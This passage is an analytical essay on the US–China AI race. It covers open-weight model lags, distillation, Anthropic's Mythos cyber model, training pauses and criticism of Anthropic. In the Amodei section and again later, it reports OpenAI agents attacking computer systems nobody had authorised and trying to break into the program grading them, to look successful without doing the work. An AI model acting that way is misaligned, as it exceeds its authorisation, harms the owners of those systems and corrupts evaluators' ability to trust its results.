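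Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a more cautious case for racing. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, he compares artificial general intelligence to a weapon more powerful than any before it, because its owner could set the equivalent of 100 million of the world's best researchers to work on anything, including a bioweapon. He concludes that the United States must both beat China and learn to control such systems reliably, which nobody yet knows how to do. He doubts that a ban would last, because when a technology is improving quickly, a country that breaks the ban can soon overtake everyone who kept to it. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he added that a lead of a year or two would leave time to slow down when the work became dangerous, but a lead of a couple of months would not.

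Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants democracies to lead and also wants the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, then tried to break into the program that was grading them. He thought even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. But he rejected a full pause because he believed authoritarian states must not take the lead.

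In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies making the racing claim. He says Anthropic wants to show that careful practices are compatible with commercial success so that rivals adopt them, not to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He admits that this approach works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one to be careful and one to build superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's own standard of care is far too low.

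Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts that technology has mostly been good for people but doubts that speed alone will keep it that way. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), he called for faster work on technologies that favour defence, such as clean indoor air, vaccines and software proven free of certain flaws. His proposal is close to Bostrom's differential technological development but puts more emphasis on avoiding central control. Such defences work even if people disagree about who the good actors are. They would be less effective against an AI system far more capable than its makers, a danger that Buterin takes seriously.

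Some critics accept part of the case for racing. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead consists of, how large it must be and how long it must last. He also asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

### How far behind China is

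We can measure the gap best for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model so anyone can download and run it. The best of these are Chinese, whereas the best American models are closed, meaning customers can only use them through the company that made them.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match the scores of closed models. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi was closer at its launch in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi scored 55 on a widely used index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google, at 53.

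Other measurements give longer lags. In a separate index, the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. It put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October, according to its *Open-weight models*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, and found it four to seven months behind at hacking. Its earlier internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a larger gap on those with secret questions, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for public tests.

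| Comparison with the best closed models | Lag |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability (Raschka) | 3 months |
| Amazon Ergo, general ability (Raschka) | 6 months |
| Best open-weight models in 2026, general ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Best open-weight models, hacking (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| GLM-5.2, hacking (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| Open-weight models, public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
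| Open-weight models, secret tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

The country with freer institutions is ahead, as the speed claim predicts, but its lead may have little to do with free criticism. In a paper on where the United States and China might stand in 2028, Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient in building these models and says democracies have much more of it. The United States also restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese researchers would probably be behind even if they were as inventive as Americans, and a gap of a few months is small for a country with worse equipment.

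The pattern of secrecy is also the opposite of what Popper's theory would suggest. Chinese companies let anyone download and study their best models, while companies in the most successful open society keep theirs private. Outside scientists can therefore examine and build on Chinese work more easily. Chinese companies have commercial reasons for publishing, since few foreign customers would otherwise try their products, but other researchers benefit just as much.

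### Copying by asking questions

The Soviet bloc needed spies to copy Western technology, but an AI company can learn a lot about a rival's model by asking it questions. In distillation, developers collect a strong model's answers and train a weaker model to give similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and put together 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can train on it many times.

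Distillation is legal and common, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. American officials say some Chinese companies do it on an industrial scale and that this may amount to stealing intellectual property. Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and gave as much credit to better engineering, algorithms and data.

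The commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that the new Kimi model refutes the idea that Chinese progress is all copying. The model improved even though American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation before its release. Moonshot also credits its previous model's success to changes it made in the underlying design, which nobody can copy by collecting answers. The design changes are better evidence than the timing, which proves little because Moonshot could have collected training material before the defences went up.

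The East German evidence suggests that both sides may be partly right. Stolen information helped most in sectors already close to the Western level, whose engineers could understand what they received, so successful copying is a sign of skill. But the stolen information also seemed to displace original research. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that relying too heavily on their own method could stifle innovation and leave developers waiting for somebody else's breakthroughs.

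The protection claim depends less on who deserves the credit than on how short the copying lag has become. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), based on more than 80 papers and patents, found that military researchers were training systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A company that sells its models' answers to millions of people can't easily stop a rival country's military from buying them.

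### What a few months can buy

A three-month lead is far too short for most of the defences a society might want. It is not long enough to pass a law, let alone build a vaccine factory or put air filters in every school.

The same lead may give a larger advantage in capability if AI research speeds up. If progress became ten times as fast, a country three months ahead would have the equivalent of two and a half years of progress at the old rate. It might then be able to do things that its rival could not resist. But everyone who had to install a defence would still have only three months to do it, and the rival would also speed up when it reached the same stage. Faster research therefore makes a short lead more useful for attacking an enemy than for protecting the public, which gives each side a reason to fear the other's lead, whatever either intends.

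A leader can also use its lead to be more careful. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November to January. The company wanted better security and a model more reliably in line with human intentions. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 people to safety work.

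The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks that the delay will make very little difference to the pace of progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks this figure is slightly too low. It expects more from another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one:

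| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and they assume that companies keep to the waiting periods throughout. But they suggest that a developer can lose six weeks on one project and hardly slow down.

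However, a delay can be worthwhile even if it doesn't slow anything. Part of the purpose was to protect the model's weights. If a rival stole them, the copying lag would fall to zero and the rival would gain months of Anthropic's work. Klaus Fuchs and other spies shortened the United States' nuclear lead by one or two years. Six weeks spent preventing a similar theft could leave the leader further ahead.

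Lifland doubts that any realistic American lead is long enough to learn to build superintelligent AI safely. He thinks this would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States cannot go slowly for that long without an agreement with China. He would pause research now, partly to show China that the offer of an agreement is serious. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then go as slowly as possible without losing. Bohr wanted something similar in 1944. Both plans are difficult because they require a closed government to let foreigners check what it is doing.

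RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explains why a company might refuse to stop alone. Suppose its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of going well if they build it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. If they stop, a competitor will build it anyway, so stopping lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. The reasoning is valid, but every company can assign 80% to itself and 60% to its rivals. They can't all be right, yet each will feel justified in continuing. Their competition may also lower both probabilities, because hurried teams take fewer precautions, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

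### A head start for defenders

Hacking is the best test so far of whether a lead in AI gives protection. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was much better than its predecessors at breaking into computers. Anthropic did not release it to the public but gave access, through Project Glasswing, to selected organisations that make or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

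In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, a better tool for both sides raised the number that attackers could exploit from 9 to 25. If attackers find a share *a* of the flaws, and defenders find and fix a different share *d*, that number is:

100 × a × (1 − d)

If attackers still find 10% but a new model raises the defenders' share from 10% to 50%, the number falls from 9 to 5. If attackers later get the model and reach 50%, but defenders have reached 90% by then, the number is still 5. A head start can therefore get defenders past the dangerous middle period, if they use it to fix what they find.

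Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, but that more than 99% of them were still unfixed at launch. Finding flaws had become much faster than repairing them. An outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), confirmed a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Epoch AI was less sure how much the model had improved on existing ways of finding them.

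The head start was also short. AISI saw one of the largest jumps it had recorded in Mythos Preview, and another in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same month. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. If AISI's estimate of the lag also applies to Mythos Preview, a freely downloadable model should match it between August and November. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reports that the security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand no longer believed that anyone could confine such abilities to well-meaning users.

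Even a successful repair can help attackers. In October, Epoch AI reported an experiment with GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the finished update reaches users. The model used the published fixes to identify the flaws and write working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Openness lets volunteers check Firefox's code for mistakes, but in this experiment it also cut the copying lag to less than the time it takes to send out an update.

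Published models raise a further problem because nobody can take them back or enforce rules on how people use them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that evaluators gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and it refused none of them. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), by contrast, reports that Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Users may be able to restore some of that ability by training the model further. Moonshot's conduct still makes it a good actor in this case, although it works under a government that jails its critics.

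Glasswing probably made some important software safer. We can't count the attacks it prevented, and other models would have found some of the same flaws. Its results fit a weak version of the protection claim, in which a lead helps if its owner shares it with defenders quickly. But Anthropic had also helped to create the danger by building the model, and it had a few months to get the flaws fixed.

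### When machines do the research

The argument so far that free societies learn faster assumes that people make the discoveries. People notice each other's mistakes, lie to bosses they fear and emigrate from tyrannies. If machines take over most research, a dictator with enough chips might escape these problems by running a million copies of a capable AI researcher, which would not emigrate.

Deutsch has long denied that AI of the current kind is creative. In his view, a creative mind invents explanations, chooses its own problems and can refuse to obey, while an AI program pursues an objective set by somebody else. Events in 2026 challenge part of this view. In October OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard questions, and in November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In *The Mathocalypse*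 (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof invents a completely new construction, which is hard to describe as rearranging what people already knew.

Deutsch could reply that people chose the problem. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 mathematical questions and that the model solved or made progress on 372 of them. Mathematicians had spent decades working out which questions were worth asking. Mathematics is also unusual because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the right form. Deutsch had already accepted that narrowing the search works well when the goal and the rules are fixed, as in chess. A conjecture may be more like a chess problem than he would once have expected, but that does not show that machines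 are as good at finding new problems as they are at solving existing ones.

The speed claim depends less on whether machines are creative than on whether they need a free society around them. A proof checker can provide criticism even where there is no freedom of speech. Bribes and threats don't change its results, and those results don't embarrass rulers. A closed state could let machines criticise each other's work as harshly as it liked while still jailing its human critics. Under Stalin, scientists could criticise each other's work freely in only a few fields, because the state could not be sure that physicists who thought freely would limit their criticism to physics.

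AI could shrink the advantage that free criticism gives an open country. Suppose free criticism makes an open country's researchers three times as productive as those of a closed country of the same size, so the open country produces 3 units of knowledge to its rival's 1. Each country then adds machines that produce another 9 units. The open country now produces 12 units to its rival's 10, so its advantage has fallen from 200% to 20%. If the closed country buys a third more machines than the open one, it leads 13 to 12.

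But this assumes that people and machines work separately. If the value of each machine's work depends on how well people choose its problems and notice its mistakes, better judgement multiplies the value of all that work. The open country would then keep its threefold advantage however many machines both countries had. Whether the speed claim holds in the future may depend on which description is more accurate.

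There is some evidence for the second. OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematical papers the day after publishing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026). Outside mathematics, many results take months of experiments to check, and some questions, such as whether a policy is fair, have no automatic test. The agents that tried to break into their own grading program had found a way to look successful without doing the work. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists also learned to please their leader, who could not tell apparent success from real success. A ruler who punishes bad news might train AI researchers to give him good news, and a million of them would then send him inflated forecasts of the wheat harvest.

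A company that trains its models to score well on tests can make the same mistake as a dictatorship, and an open society can guard against this only if someone outside the company can examine the models. As machines do more of the work, fewer people may understand it well enough to criticise it. Popper's argument that criticism drives progress would still be true, but free countries could lose that benefit just by no longer checking the work.

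### Who the good actors are

In AI, people who want good actors to win disagree about who the good actors are. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an effort led by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. It says that Anthropic warns of the dangers of AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and that the company has weakened its safety pledges while using its reputation for safety to win investors and influence. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement has more than 1,000 signatures and that the share sale raised over $81 billion.

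Steven Pinker signed the statement, as did Nate Soares, whose institute has warned for years that superintelligence could kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who became known for arguing that technology should advance as fast as possible. The range of signers makes the statement harder to dismiss as the work of one faction, but it also means they do not agree on what a good AI company would do instead. Soares wants nobody to build superintelligence for now, while Verdon distrusts the people who want to control who builds it.

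Anthropic's defenders can point to what it has given up. It kept Mythos Preview off the market, agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees, and delayed a model in the middle of a race. RogerDearnaley adds that it has moved researchers from improving its models to safety work, which he considers another sacrifice, and he thinks its position is rational given its stated aims. Another commenter, Archimedes, asks whether the delay might just be a planned gap between training runs. Outsiders can't easily tell, which is a weakness of any argument that depends on a company's intentions.

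Whether Anthropic is a good actor depends on which of the three definitions one uses. Its stated ends are good, but so are those of nearly every AI company. Its conduct is mixed, since it has taken precautions but also helped speed up the technology it warns about. Its institutions are the hardest to judge, because a company's employees and customers can't vote out its leaders as citizens of a democracy can. The same applies to its American rivals. In an open society, journalists, courts and legislators can criticise these companies, but that does not make the companies themselves open.

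States are no easier to classify as good or bad actors. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* describes Amodei's demand that democracies avoid using AI in ways that would make them resemble their autocratic enemies. *AI-tocracy* showed how useful facial recognition is to a government that fears protest, and an elected government could buy the same software. A democracy that won the AI race and then used AI to watch its critics would become a bad actor.

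Popper asked how to limit the damage that bad rulers can do. The equivalent question for AI is who can find a company's mistakes and stop it, whatever its intentions. Amodei's proposed legislation would partly address this by requiring testing, placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, and giving the government power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports all of these, but warns that officials will have to make disputed judgements, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risk well.
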